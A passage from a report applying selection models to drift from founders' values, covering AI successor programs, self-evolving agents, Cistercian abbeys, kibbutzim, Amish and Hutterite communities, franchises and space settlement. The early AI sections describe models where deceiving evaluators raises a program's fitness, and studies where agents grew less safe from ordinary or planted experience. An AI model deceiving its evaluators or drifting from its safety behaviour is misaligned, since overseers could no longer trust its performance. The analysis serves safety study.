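The remedies worked poorly on their own. Gradually improving the evaluators' ability to detect true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value. Combining both with random replacement of beliefs cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while scores barely changed. Random replacement probably helped by supplying new beliefs for the better tests to select. Eicher did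 not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are needed. The simulation also assumes that beliefs act independently and their effects simply add up, which is doubtful for AI systems and religious orders.

### Programs that design their successors

Harris asks what selection would do to AI programs that write their own successors. In biology most mutations are small and random, but a program might design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris models the lineages as a branching tree that never returns to an earlier design. Each program proposes its successors, and humans set its fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants receive.

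If copying is perfect, average fitness can't fall. When the score in the Price equation is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by its average, which is never negative. This is a version of a theorem that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. With perfect copying, average fitness among the 100 houses would rise from 1.1 to 1.136 in a generation, so the houses would multiply faster while the founders' rule became less common.

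Without perfect copying, there is no such guarantee. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program designs one successor less fit than itself, so fitness can fall to zero. Selection cannot prevent this because there is only one line. More generally, a program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants, so a program that performs well but designs poor successors will lose out to one that performs less well but designs better ones.

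Harris proves that, under a condition called *η-locking*, fitness rises to the highest level the programs can reach. Every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further locked copies. The locked copies of a good design preserve it and outgrow every line that multiplies more slowly, until the locked copies of a better design outgrow them.

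The proof also requires an upper limit on fitness. Without one, each new design might be so much fitter than the last that the older locked copies never matter, and programs with zero fitness could remain a large part of the population. A weaker condition, under which every program has some chance of having a successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees a minimum long-run average growth rate but still allows fitness to keep rising and falling.

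Locking a rule does not by itself preserve the founders' version. If one daughter house in twenty copied its parent's rule exactly, and all its descendants did the same, the mountains would eventually fill with copies of whichever rule left the most successors. The outcome could look much like lock-in, but the founders' values would survive only if their rule was the fittest.

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. If the two evolve independently, and locking and the upper limit hold, selection maximises both, because the highest possible total requires the highest possible value of each part. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling a person.

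The result depends heavily on adding the two parts together. If evaluators caught deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, deception would lower fitness. If deception took effort away from a program's work, selection might settle on a mixture or on honesty. Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out communication between programs and responses to human behaviour. The model shows that rewarding deception can select for it even when capability is improving, but it does not show how much deception real evaluators reward.

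### How common drift is without an attacker

There is less evidence about AI systems that accumulate changes in ordinary use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2 October 2026) surveys 683 papers related to AI agents that save memories, skills or procedures and reuse them later. Such an agent selects among versions of its own habits whenever it keeps a method that worked and discards one that didn't.

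In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite research in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe, so drift can happen without an attacker. In other studies, researchers planted misleading experiences, and agents applied the lessons in situations where they caused harm. But Chen and colleagues find that existing work has not established how common drift is when nobody is trying to cause it. The studies that planted bad lessons are weak evidence of how often agents would learn such lessons by themselves.

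They propose a separate test in which an agent would learn from ordinary successes, failures, refusals and corrections, with no malicious material, while researchers repeatedly asked it the same safety questions. The researchers would also record which lessons the agent rejected and which were never available to it. Without those records, they could not tell whether selection had changed the agent's behaviour or the agent had never encountered a reason for caution.

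The questions have to stay fixed because some agents revise their standard of success along with their methods. Their scores could then rise only because the standard had changed, much as an account of the founders' purposes written late in a house's history can make the house look loyal to them after it has changed. The proposed measure of drift is the distance between the agent's first answers and its later ones. This distance includes improvements, so someone would still have to judge whether each new answer was better or worse.

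## What happened in communities and companies that copied themselves

To apply the Price equation to real communities, a historian would need to know which version of the doctrine each community inherited, whether that version later changed, and how many successors the community left. Complete records of this kind are rare, but Cistercian abbeys, kibbutzim, Amish and Hutterite communities, and franchise chains have each left partial ones.

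### Cistercian abbeys

Robert, the abbot of Molesme in Burgundy, led about twenty monks into the woods at Cîteaux, and they became the first Cistercians. They wanted to follow Benedict's Rule more strictly, live in seclusion and support themselves by their own work. Like the Franciscans a century later, they defined themselves partly by what they would not own. Their early statutes barred them from owning churches, manors or serfs, and from taking burial fees, rents, tithes on other people's harvests or income from mills and ovens. Most abbeys lived on such income, which involved their monks in the affairs of parishes and estates.

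A mother house founded a daughter by sending out an abbot and twelve monks with a set of service books. The order's constitution, the Charter of Charity, required every house to interpret Benedict's Rule as Cîteaux did and keep the same chants and customs. The abbot of each mother house inspected its daughters every year. All the abbots met annually at Cîteaux in a general chapter, where they could discipline one another and make new rules.

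The Cistercian order had more than 300 abbeys by 1153 and eventually about 700 for men, but its branches grew unevenly. Cîteaux founded its first four daughter abbeys between 1113 and 1115. About half of all the abbeys descended from one of these, Clairvaux, and fewer than twenty from La Ferté, the oldest. On the traditional account all four had the same rules, so differences in doctrine probably don't explain the uneven growth. A likelier reason is that Clairvaux's first abbot, Bernard, was the most famous preacher of his day and attracted recruits and patrons. Any local habits at Clairvaux would have spread with his fame, whether or not they were useful.

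The refusals did not last. Donors offered land with tenants, mills or tithes already attached, and an abbot who objected to these might lose the land. In 1147 the order admitted the congregation of Savigny, about thirty abbeys that kept the churches and tithes they already held. By 1169 Pope Alexander III was reproaching Cistercians for owning villages and churches, contrary to their founding principles. From 1208 the general chapter let abbeys lease out poor or distant land. Leasing spread as there were fewer lay brothers to work the fields, and by the late fourteenth century many abbeys lived largely on rents.

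The monks had refused to live on other people's tithes, but in 1132 Pope Innocent II excused them from paying tithes on land they worked themselves. Parish clergy then lost income whenever an abbey bought a field, and the monks became notorious for not paying. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council made them pay on any such land they acquired from then on.

The yearly meeting could restrain one abbot who strayed, but it was much less effective when most abbots wanted the same exception. They could then make the exception official, and the order's system for keeping its houses uniform would spread it to all of them.

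The historian Louis Lekai, himself a Cistercian, described this history in *The Cistercians: Ideals and Reality* (1977) as a series of compromises between the founders' programme and what large communities needed to support themselves. He argued that the founders had a demanding ideal from early on and that success made it harder to keep. In this report's terms, abbeys adapted locally and the general chapter made some of their adaptations law.

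In *The Cistercian Evolution* (2000), Constance Berman challenged the accepted account of the order's beginnings, arguing that the founding narratives and the Charter of Charity date from decades later than historians had thought, and that no order with a general chapter existed until after the middle of the twelfth century. She also argued that most early "daughters" were existing religious communities that adopted Cistercian customs, rather than colonies of monks sent from Burgundy. Her earlier work on southern France had shown that abbeys there bought land that other people already farmed, along with the tithes on it.

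If Berman is right, an abbey that took tithes in 1140 may have broken no rule, because nobody had yet written one against it. Reformers in the 1160s could have written the refusals and attributed their own programme to the founders. The houses' early practices would then be evidence that they varied from the start, and much of the supposed drift would never have happened.

Other specialists disputed her dates. Chrysogonus Waddell, a Trappist monk who had edited the early texts, defended an earlier origin based on the manuscripts, although he agreed that the texts had been revised several times. The late dating remains a minority view, but Berman's point about existing communities is easier to accept, since Savigny is an undisputed example. The order could therefore change through mergers, even if every abbey founded faithful copies and kept its own practice the same.

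### Kibbutzim

Young socialists from eastern Europe founded most of the kibbutzim, the communal settlements of Israel. The first, Degania, dates from 1910, and most date from the 1930s and 1940s. The founders wanted to live as equals and look after one another. Members pooled everything they earned and received equal shares whatever their work. They had no private property, and those who left could not take a share of the common property.

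Groups of young people who had trained together started new kibbutzim, which joined national federations. The federations recommended a standard of living for all their members, and kibbutzim guaranteed one another's debts. A kibbutz also couldn't easily change its rules on pay. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* that a change needed 75 per cent of the votes at a meeting attended by at least two-thirds of the members, and then approval from a state registrar.

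These safeguards did not preserve equal sharing. Pay began to change in 1996, when four kibbutzim first let members keep their incomes, according to *Wage differentials common in kibbutzim* in The Canadian Jewish News. Palgi reports in *Kibbutz* that by early 2016 about 78 per cent of kibbutzim paid members according to the market value of their work. Reformed kibbutzim still taxed members to support the old and the badly paid. The Cato Institute gives marginal rates of 20 to 50 per cent, compared with an effective 100 per cent under equal sharing.

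In *The Limits of Equality* (2007), the economist Ran Abramitzky explains why some kibbutzim changed and others did not by treating a kibbutz as a form of insurance. Young people join before they know how much they will be able to earn and agree to share whatever they earn, but those who turn out to be good earners can leave.

Suppose half the members could earn 12 outside and half could earn 6. An equal split of earnings gives everyone 9, and income from common property adds to it. If the property yields 4 a head, everyone gets 13 and nobody gains by leaving. If it yields only 1, everyone gets 10, and the good earners can do better elsewhere. In the model, equal sharing keeps everyone only if

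K ≥ (θH − θL) / 2,

where K is the common wealth per member and θH and θL are the high and low earnings. Below that level the best the kibbutz can do is to pay the good earners 12 and the others 8. The low earners would also end up with 8 if the kibbutz insisted on equality and lost its good earners, because they would then divide all the common property among themselves. This may help to explain why people with little to gain from market wages voted for them.

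Abramitzky used a financial crisis to test the model. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily during a period of high inflation, when debts were easy to repay. In 1985 the government's anti-inflation programme suddenly made the debts expensive, and how badly a kibbutz suffered depended partly on when it had borrowed. A later settlement with the banks and the government ended the mutual guarantee, so each kibbutz had to live on its own resources.

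Among 184 kibbutzim, those that were richer after the crisis were more likely to keep equal sharing. An increase of one standard deviation in Abramitzky's wealth score raised the probability of keeping it from about 14 to 26 per cent, and lowered that of adopting the least equal arrangement from 57 to 36 per cent. Kibbutzim in the more socialist Artzi federation were also more likely to keep equal sharing (23 per cent compared with 13.5). Without other controls, wealth alone accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in equality, ideology alone for 6 per cent, and both together for 17 per cent. The number of members made no clear difference.

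Abramitzky concludes that economic forces mattered more than ideology. The evidence that wealth had a substantial effect is good, but the evidence that it mattered more than ideology is weaker. Voting records and federation membership are crude measures of belief, so they tend to understate its influence. Careful management might also explain part of wealth's apparent effect, since the same managers could have both avoided bad loans and kept members' trust. With 83 per cent of the variation unexplained, neither factor comes close to determining what a kibbutz did.

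Abramitzky and colleagues also examined members' values. They compared 61 kibbutzim that reformed in the year before a national election with 59 that reformed in the year after one. Members of those that had already reformed voted less for the left and more for the centre and right. Reform changed voting in the less ideological Takam federation but not in Artzi. In surveys from 1993 to 2011, support for unequal wages began to rise about two years before a reform, when members typically started to debate it, and rose further after it passed.

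Members therefore seem to have changed their values partly because they had changed their practice. But reform had no effect on belief in the principle "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs", and it increased support for a guarantee to weaker members. The founders had treated equal pay and mutual aid as one ideal, but under pressure members seem to have separated the two and kept mutual aid.

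The official standard changed too. Palgi describes how differential pay did not fit the legal definition of a kibbutz, so the government decided in 2002 to appoint a committee, which recognised a new type called the "renewed kibbutz". Someone who later counted kibbutzim by the revised definition would not have recorded differential pay as a departure.

### The Amish and the Hutterites

The Amish separated from other Anabaptists, Protestants who baptise only believers, in the 1690s. Their leader, Jakob Ammann, wanted stricter discipline, including the shunning of expelled members. Today each church district of a few dozen families sets its own *Ordnung*, the rules for dress, technology and daily life. Members reaffirm it before communion and choose their ministers by lot from among themselves. Young people decide whether to be baptised and are free to leave, but a baptised member who leaves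 may be shunned.

No organisation has authority over the districts. Petrovich (2017), in *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations?*, explains that districts choose which others to be in fellowship with. He sorts most of them into six major affiliations, which the Amish rank from "low" (strict) to "high" (permissive). The Swartzentruber Amish, near the low end, do not allow a storm front on a buggy.

Amish church districts worship in members' homes, so they have to divide as they grow. *Amish Church District Fissioning and Watershed Boundaries among Holmes County, Ohio, Amish* (2014) reports that the dividing lines often follow ridges and streams. These lines don't sort people by opinion, so a new district should begin with much the same views as the old one. New versions of Amish practice come mainly from quarrels. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline* dates the Swartzentruber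 separation from the Old Order churches to 1913–1918. In 1927 another division produced the Beachy Amish, who soon adopted cars and electricity.

Converts are very rare. Amish America's *Study* reports research that found only 154 outsiders joining in nearly a century. An affiliation's growth therefore depends almost entirely on how many children its members have and how many of them stay. Troyer's *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio* (2022) counted live births to women aged 45 and over, and Quaker Theology's *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* gives the share of children who stayed in Ohio in 2005. Multiplying the two, and halving the result because each child has two parents, gives a rough measure of fitness:

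| Affiliation, from permissive to strict | Births per woman | Children who stay | Successors per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Order | 5.76 | 60% | 1.7 |
| Old Order | 6.09 | 86% | 2.6 |
| Andy Weaver | 7.79 | 97% | 3.8 |

If the Old Order, New Order and Andy Weaver Amish began with equal numbers and kept these birth and retention rates, the Andy Weaver Amish would make up 70 per cent of the total after three generations and the New Order 7 per cent. Retention explains more of the difference between those two groups than births do, but births explain more of the difference between the Andy Weaver and Old Order Amish.

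The two strictest groups in Troyer's count had still more births, 8.68 for the Hostetler group and 10.42 for the Swartzentruber. National figures fit this pattern. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) estimates how many children a woman would have if she stayed married throughout her fertile years. The estimate was 7.1 from Amish directories, which leave out many of the strictest churches, and 11.2 for Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who lived on farms without a telephone. The second sample is small, but its members are probably among the most traditional Amish.

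Selection here seems to favour strict versions, the opposite of what happened among the houses that charged for beds. This selection could continue even if many children of strict parents moved to more relaxed churches. By the condition for a lasting share, a group with 3.8 successors per member could lose up to about 31 per cent of them in each generation to a group with 2.6 and still remain in the mixture.

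However, the larger this flow is, the more the table may overstate how fast the strict version grows. Parents can pass on Amish membership without passing on their own degree of strictness. If the retention figures count children who join any Amish church, an Andy Weaver child who becomes Old Order is counted as "retained" and appears in the wrong row.

It is also uncertain whether strictness itself keeps young people Amish. In MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, the sociologist Donald Kraybill observes that conservative Amish tend to live in more secluded places, where the outside world can seem distant and intimidating. Progressive families already live much like neighbouring churches that allow cars, so leaving is a smaller change for their children. A rule against telephones and a remote farm may both keep children at home, and strict groups tend to have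 both.

The strictest version is not necessarily the one the founders intended. Many rules that now separate the affiliations concern things invented long after Ammann's death, such as telephones. A strict church may be preserving the customs of 1900 more carefully than what the founders intended in the 1690s. Selection for strictness would protect the founders' values only where the rules still serve those values.

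The Hutterites, another Anabaptist group, have held property in common since the sixteenth century. About 400 of them settled in three colonies in the United States in the 1870s. *Protocol*, a plan for an influenza study, reports 30,665 people in 341 colonies in Canada, about three-quarters of all colonies. That implies around 455 colonies in all by about 2009, so the number doubled every eighteen years on average.

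Hutterite colonies copy themselves with unusual care. When a colony grows too large, it buys land for a daughter colony and divides its members into two balanced groups of families. Traditionally both groups pack, and they draw lots to decide which one moves, so the parent colony can't use the division to get rid of awkward members and restless members can't choose to leave. In many colonies, preachers also read out sermons that their predecessors wrote in the seventeenth century, so members hear the original teaching every week, though they still interpret what they hear.

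There is much less evidence of selection among Hutterite versions. *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression* combined data on the Lehrerleut, usually considered the strictest branch, with data on the more liberal Schmiedeleut, because their colonies did not differ significantly in size when they divided or afterwards. This is little evidence of how fast each branch grows, since colonies can take different lengths of time to reach the same size. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* gives an average of about ten children per married woman for those born up to the early 1900s, when Hutterites still strictly refused birth control. Fertility later fell steeply, so a population can copy its colonies carefully for generations and still give up a practice that had helped it grow.

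The contrast between Hutterites and kibbutzim fits Abramitzky's model well. Kibbutzim paid for as much as fourteen years of schooling for their children, which raised what an able member could earn outside. Hutterite children generally finish school at 15, and members who leave take no property with them, so they have less to gain by leaving. But Hutterites also believe that God requires them to share, and we can't tell from these two populations how much of the Hutterites' stability comes from that belief.

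### Franchises

A franchise chain licenses other people to run copies of a business. Its founders usually want reliable service and a profit, so a shop that changes the menu may still serve their purpose even though it departs from their doctrine. Franchise chains are therefore better evidence about how closely copies follow the original, and whether they survive, than about values.

Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski argued in *Replication as Strategy* (2001) that companies in more than sixty industries grow mainly by opening similar outlets, and that this is harder than repeating a simple formula. A company first has to experiment until it finds a format that works and learns which features are worth copying. Winter and Szulanski called the ideal set of these features the "Arrow core", after the economist Kenneth Arrow. The company then stops experimenting and copies the format on a large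 scale. It typically controls the copies with manuals, training, inspections and a contract it can end, and it keeps a working outlet for newcomers to imitate.

The working outlet matters as a model because no one fully understands why it succeeds. A manager who drops a feature that looks pointless may remove something other features depend on, like the cook who skips a step in preparing cassava. If an exact copy fails, the manager can compare it with the original and look for the difference, but if she has made ten improvements at once, she can't tell which one caused the failure.

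Szulanski and Robert Jensen found support for this in Mail Boxes Etc., an American chain of postal and business-service shops. Its licensee in Israel altered the format from the start, and the network there hardly grew. It grew quickly after he began to follow the original closely. A later comparison across countries also linked early changes to slower growth. In *Reproducing Knowledge* (2012), Winter, Szulanski and colleagues found that individual outlets in a large franchise organisation were more likely to fail if they departed from the template.

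*Selection*, a chapter from a book on evolution in organisations, advises young firms that might not survive to exploit what they know first and explore later. Theorists of learning often recommend the opposite order. But a new firm has little money to spare for mistakes, while an established one can afford experiments. On this reasoning, an outlet should copy first and adapt later, when it has customers and some savings.

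According to the same chapter, a strategy can look good among survivors and still lead to more failures overall. If four in ten adapters closed within two years and the other six did very well, a visitor touring the chain in the third year would see only the six and might recommend adaptation to everyone.

Outlets may also deviate from the format for different reasons. *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* notes that earlier research attributed deviation either to misplaced local adaptation or to routines that drifted without anyone thinking about them. It adds that deviation can be a side effect of attempts to share knowledge within the company. If so, a company that prevents every deviation may lose improvements that its other outlets could copy.

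### Separating selection from conversion and outside causes

The kibbutzim give the clearest evidence of conversion. The journalist Ron Friedman reported that 188 of them, or 72 per cent, had adopted differential pay. That implies a total of about 260, compared with the 268 that Abramitzky counted in 1995. Existing kibbutzim voted to change. The reform can't have spread through new kibbutzim replacing old ones that died out, because the total hardly changed.

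Conversion, in which members change their minds, is harder to prove inside each kibbutz. The surveys were anonymous and questioned different samples of people, so they can't track one member's opinions over time. But over a fifth of members left between 1983 and 1995, and Abramitzky found that leavers were better educated and more skilled than those who stayed. They had the most to gain from market wages, so their departure should have lowered overall support for reform. That makes it more likely that many of those who stayed changed their minds, although younger members coming of age may account for some of the shift. The voting results also point to conversion, since few members would have come or gone in the year or so between the two groups' reforms.

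Wealth and state policy affected all the kibbutzim. The Forward's *The Kibbutz at 100* attributes the collapse of their economic model to world economic conditions and the end of state support. The Jerusalem Post notes that moshavim, Israeli farming villages whose members kept separate households, also abandoned many of their cooperative systems for produce and credit. Moshav members had never shared incomes equally, so problems specific to equal pay can't fully explain why both kinds of community moved away from cooperation.

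Because the crisis came from outside the kibbutzim, Abramitzky could use it to measure the effect of wealth. The 16 religious kibbutzim escaped the crisis, and many kept equal sharing, but they also had religious reasons to keep it. Their example therefore doesn't show whether wealth or belief was responsible.

Among the Amish, the case for selection is much stronger. The affiliations in Holmes County share a legal system and a local economy, so these can't easily explain why some grow faster than others. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, which may have helped every affiliation keep its young. That could explain why the Amish as a whole grow, but hardly why retention ranges from 60 to 97 per cent across affiliations.

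The age structure of the churches also agrees with the table. Mackay, in *Amish Population Pyramids*, found the broad base of a fast-growing population in the Andy Weaver and Old Order churches, but not in the New Order. These figures don't show how much strictness contributes to the growth. Measuring this would require comparing strict and permissive families who live equally far from town and do similar work, and recording which church each child joins. Conversion may meanwhile have the opposite effect. If every affiliation slowly relaxes its rules while the strictest ones multiply fastest, the average Amish household could stay about as strict as before.

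The Cistercian records do not yet support a firm division between replacement and conversion. Savigny's entry was replacement, because it added thirty abbeys with different practices at once. The spread of leasing looks more like conversion, because the abbots in the general chapter changed the rules for existing houses. After the Black Death, scarce labour pushed landlords of all kinds towards leasing, so outside pressure probably explains much of what the monks did then. Outside pressure explains less of what they did in 1208, when many English landlords were taking their estates back under direct management.

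Selection among Cistercian houses would be worth testing by tracing which abbeys founded which. If abbeys that accepted tithes early founded more daughter houses than their sister houses did, and those daughters also accepted tithes, selection would have favoured the relaxed practice. Historians could check this house by house in charters that record gifts and purchases. The size of Clairvaux's line alone can't show selection, because Bernard's reputation would have enlarged it under almost any rule.

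The franchise studies have the best records of which outlets survived, but outlets can adapt because they are failing, as well as fail because they adapted. Suppose 80 outlets are in good towns, where 10 per cent fail, and 20 are in poor towns, where half fail. Three-quarters of the owners in poor towns try something new out of desperation, compared with a tenth in good towns. Even if the changes have no effect on survival, 36 per cent of the outlets that adapt will fail, compared with 13 per cent of those that don't.

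Researchers can reduce this problem by recording changes before sales begin to fall and by comparing outlets in similar towns. They also need to know who closed each outlet, because a company that ends the contracts of owners who break its rules will remove some adapters however well they were trading. The Israeli case avoids part of the problem because the same licensee tried both methods in the same country. But he tried exact copying second, after several years of learning what Israeli customers wanted.

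## Selection among settlements spreading through space

Cistercian abbots met once a year to correct one another, but settlers around different stars couldn't do this. If two settlements were a hundred light-years apart, one that complained about the other would wait at least two hundred years for a reply. By then the offender might have founded several daughter settlements. Nobody has settled another star, but economists and philosophers have modelled the process, partly because selection could continue among settlements for a very long time with little to interrupt it.

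### Hanson's four premises

The best-known model comes from Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but his argument applies equally to human descendants. A settlement begins when a *seed*, a craft of unspecified size, lands at a place with usable material, such as a star system. The settlers build up an economy there and launch seeds of their own. His argument has four premises:

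1. Settlers' values differ, or can change as settlements multiply.
2. Each settlement is free to act on its values.
3. Nobody enforces ownership of empty systems, so each one goes to whoever arrives first.
4. The expansion lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

Hanson concludes from these that the settlers at the leading edge will eventually be those who do whatever it takes to stay there. Nobody has to plan or want this. Settlers who pause for a few centuries to pursue something else, such as music, may live very well, but others will reach the next systems first.

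The second premise would not hold at first. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson explains that an economy near Earth that was still growing quickly could send richer and more advanced forces after any colonists who broke away. Once growth and innovation slowed, the centre would lose this advantage, and colonists moving away fast enough would be out of reach of its threats and rewards. Hanson also describes an alternative in which a strong central government keeps all colonists' personalities nearly alike for a million years. Under such a government, colonists who all wanted slow expansion would get it.

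The model also assumes that daughter settlements tend to inherit their parents' behaviour, as with the houses, and that technology has stopped improving. If it were still improving, later settlers with better ships could overtake earlier ones. Hanson sees at least a 5 per cent chance that all his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years, which makes the model a scenario worth analysing rather than a forecast.

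Some astronomers expected selection to have the opposite effect. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that civilisations that settle disputes by violence would destroy themselves soon after inventing the weapons to do it, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to settle much of the galaxy. This is plausible for a species on one planet, but if settlements were light-years apart, one could turn aggressive and destroy itself while the others survived. If it expanded instead, it would gain territory. Restraint that helped a species survive on its home planet might therefore become a handicap once it had spread to other stars.

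### One surviving seed

Hanson states the condition for staying at the front mathematically. Suppose a settlement launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey on average. The expected number of survivors is then

G = N / A

N increases with the time settlers spend building up their economy, and A increases with the distance x that the seeds travel. If T is the time from one landing to the next, including the stay and the flight, the line of settlements advances at a speed of x/T. The front moves at the highest speed a line can sustain without dying out:

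w = the maximum of x/T, provided that G ≥ 1

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light and half of the surviving seeds are lost every ten light-years. A settlement can build four seeds after 20 years, 32 after 40 and 64 after 100, with growth slowing as the best material runs out.

| Stay before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Length of a generation | Speed of advance |
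|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4 | 20 light-years | 60 years | 0.33 of light speed |
| 40 years | 32 | 50 light-years | 140 years | 0.36 of light speed |
| 100 years | 64 | 60 light-years | 220 years | 0.27 of light speed |

The best of these three options is to stay for 40 years and leave when growth slows. This agrees with another of Hanson's results, that settlers at the front do not leave while their growth is speeding up, provided the risk per light-year is constant.

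The winners have, on average, only one surviving seed per settlement. A settlement could launch the same 32 seeds at targets only 40 light-years away, where two would survive on average and its line would double every generation. But a generation would last 120 years, so the line would advance at 0.33 of light speed. After a million years it would be about 24,000 light-years behind the settlers who had aimed further. Any line that was multiplying at the front could gain speed by aiming further and accepting fewer survivors, and some line eventually would. The front is therefore stable only when, on average, exactly one seed from each settlement founds another.

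Hanson points out that plants do much the same, since a plant may scatter thousands of seeds and leave one successor. The condition is slightly looser for a front that expands as a sphere. Each generation has a larger volume to fill, so settlers must slow down enough for extra seeds to survive.

By this stage, settlements would have little left over for anything the founders cared about besides speed, because one that spent its wealth on schools or temples would lose to one that spent it on shielding. Hanson calculates how much it would be worth spending on tougher seeds. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root, so a million tougher seeds would be as effective as a trillion ordinary ones.

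### What happens to slower settlers

Settlers can lose the race for the front without dying out. The volume a wave of settlers can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so, as Hanson notes, a second wave moving at 79 per cent of the speed of the first would reach about half as much space. In the example, the settlers with two surviving seeds move at 93 per cent of the front's speed and would reach 81 per cent as much space.

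Hanson compares the first wave to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The fastest settlers would use up whatever supported rapid growth and move on, leaving later arrivals with resources that take a long time to exploit, such as starlight and gas clouds. Anyone who fell behind but kept the same preferences would take little interest in these and would want to catch up. A patient second wave might live on them. Hanson acknowledges that his 1998 model offers little insight into such waves, or into how the values of people left far behind the front might change.

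Hanson's later essay describes the region behind the front differently. Settlers can occasionally leave a few people behind to develop a system permanently and still stay competitive. Hanson argues that selection would act only weakly against this, because it takes so few of the settlers' resources. A moderately developed system would also be hard to invade, since attackers would use more resources crossing space than they could gain. Long after the front had passed, a region's inhabitants would therefore descend mainly from whoever had chosen to stay.

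Suppose one group makes up 30 per cent of the settlers at the front and leaves a permanent community in every tenth system. The other group makes up 70 per cent and leaves one in every hundredth. If all these communities later spread to neighbouring systems at the same rate, the smaller group will hold about 81 per cent of the region. Selection at the front would still favour speed, but most people would live elsewhere, under values that this selection had hardly affected.

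Hanson expects the habits of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary, because they would depend on details of how settlers' behaviour is passed on. Weak selection gives the founders' values a slightly better chance of surviving than the wildfire does, but it leaves just as much room for any other values the settlers happened to bring. He adds that selection among the permanent communities might eventually favour some habits over others, but leaves that question open.

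### Settlers who race first

In a more optimistic reply in 2012, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy and interesting lives. If the Eudaimonians stopped at each star to do this, the Locusts would take almost everything. But the Eudaimonians could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start making life good.

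This plan adds a few instructions to each probe, which would already carry machinery, fuel, shielding and huge stores of astronomical and technical data. Shulman suggested that the added instructions might increase the data by one part in a billion and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time a Locust probe had travelled 10 billion light-years, its Eudaimonian rival would be 0.01 light-year behind. Chance differences between journeys, such as uneven spacing of stars, would matter far more.

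That handicap is too small to decide the race over the distances the two civilisations could reach, though it would eventually do so in an endless universe. If they started ten light-years apart, the lag would equal that distance only after they had travelled 10 trillion light-years. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, and Shulman put the limit at a few billion light-years.

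He also thought the Eudaimonians could avoid much of the waste. Locusts behind the front might dismantle whole solar systems for a minute gain in speed elsewhere. The Eudaimonians would do some of this too early in the race, when a small gain could win many systems, but they could stop as the reachable universe filled up and there was less left to win. He also argued that digital instructions resist mutation far better than genes do, because machines can compare copies and correct errors.

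These arguments count against different parts of Hanson's case. The finite universe counts against the fourth premise, that selection has long enough to work. Reliable digital copying counts against part of the first, because it stops values from changing on the way, but it doesn't remove differences that existed at the start. The plan to race first and live well later is compatible with all four premises, but it counts against Hanson's inference from them that settlers with different values will behave differently at the front. If they behave almost identically while competing, the covariance in the Price equation is close to zero, however much their ultimate aims differ.

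Hanson accepted this logic in the comments. He agreed that a group that held a large part of the frontier at the start could end up with a large part of the unspoilt resources if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else. It would have to wait to use its systems for its own ends until they were too far behind the frontier to make a difference there. He said this requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

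Shulman's answer is convincing for machines whose instructions really are fixed, but those instructions would have to survive a long period in which nobody used them. A probe that had lost the instruction about welfare would fly just as well as one that had kept it, so selection would not remove the faulty lineage, and the instruction would survive only through accurate copying. If probes crossed 10 billion light-years in hops of 10,000, each lineage would be copied a million times. For half the lineages to keep the instruction, the chance of losing it could be no more than about seven in ten million per copy. Digital files that are checked for errors might well be copied that accurately, but no religious order could pass on its doctrine with so few losses.

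Communities of people would also be prone to treating a means as an end. The first generation might race to settle space because it wanted room for happy lives later. Its distant descendants would have learned from their parents that a good settlement launches early and wastes nothing, and they might have no reason to stop. Shulman suggested instead that the probes could be told only to obey orders sent after them. This leaves the choice open for longer, but whoever sends the orders by then may no longer share the founders' values.

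In a short race, starting positions would matter much more than selection along the way. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers two groups from the same species that compete for the universe and can see each other's actions. He finds that the group with more resources completely pre-empts the other, and that it is effective to expand slowly nearby at first, gather resources and then expand quickly into distant regions. If starting resources decide the race, the winner's values could spread even if they gave it no advantage.

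### Probes that displace their ancestors

All of this puts great weight on accurate copying. Other researchers have considered what would happen if copying failed and some self-replicating probes began to consume others for material. They were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy seems to have had ample time to fill with alien probes, yet we see none. Some people suggested that mutant predators might keep the number of probes down.

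The usual tool is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. In their simplest form, with x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, they are

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

The prey multiply at a rate a, and meetings with predators reduce their numbers at a rate set by b. Predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate set by c, and die at a rate d. If prey become scarce, the predators starve and the prey recover. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan 2019) applied equations of this type to a network of stars, limiting how many probes each star could support and letting probes move between stars. Whether the populations oscillated or settled down depended sensitively on the rates. In either case, large numbers of the original probes could persist throughout the galaxy, so predators were a weak explanation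 for the apparent absence of probes.

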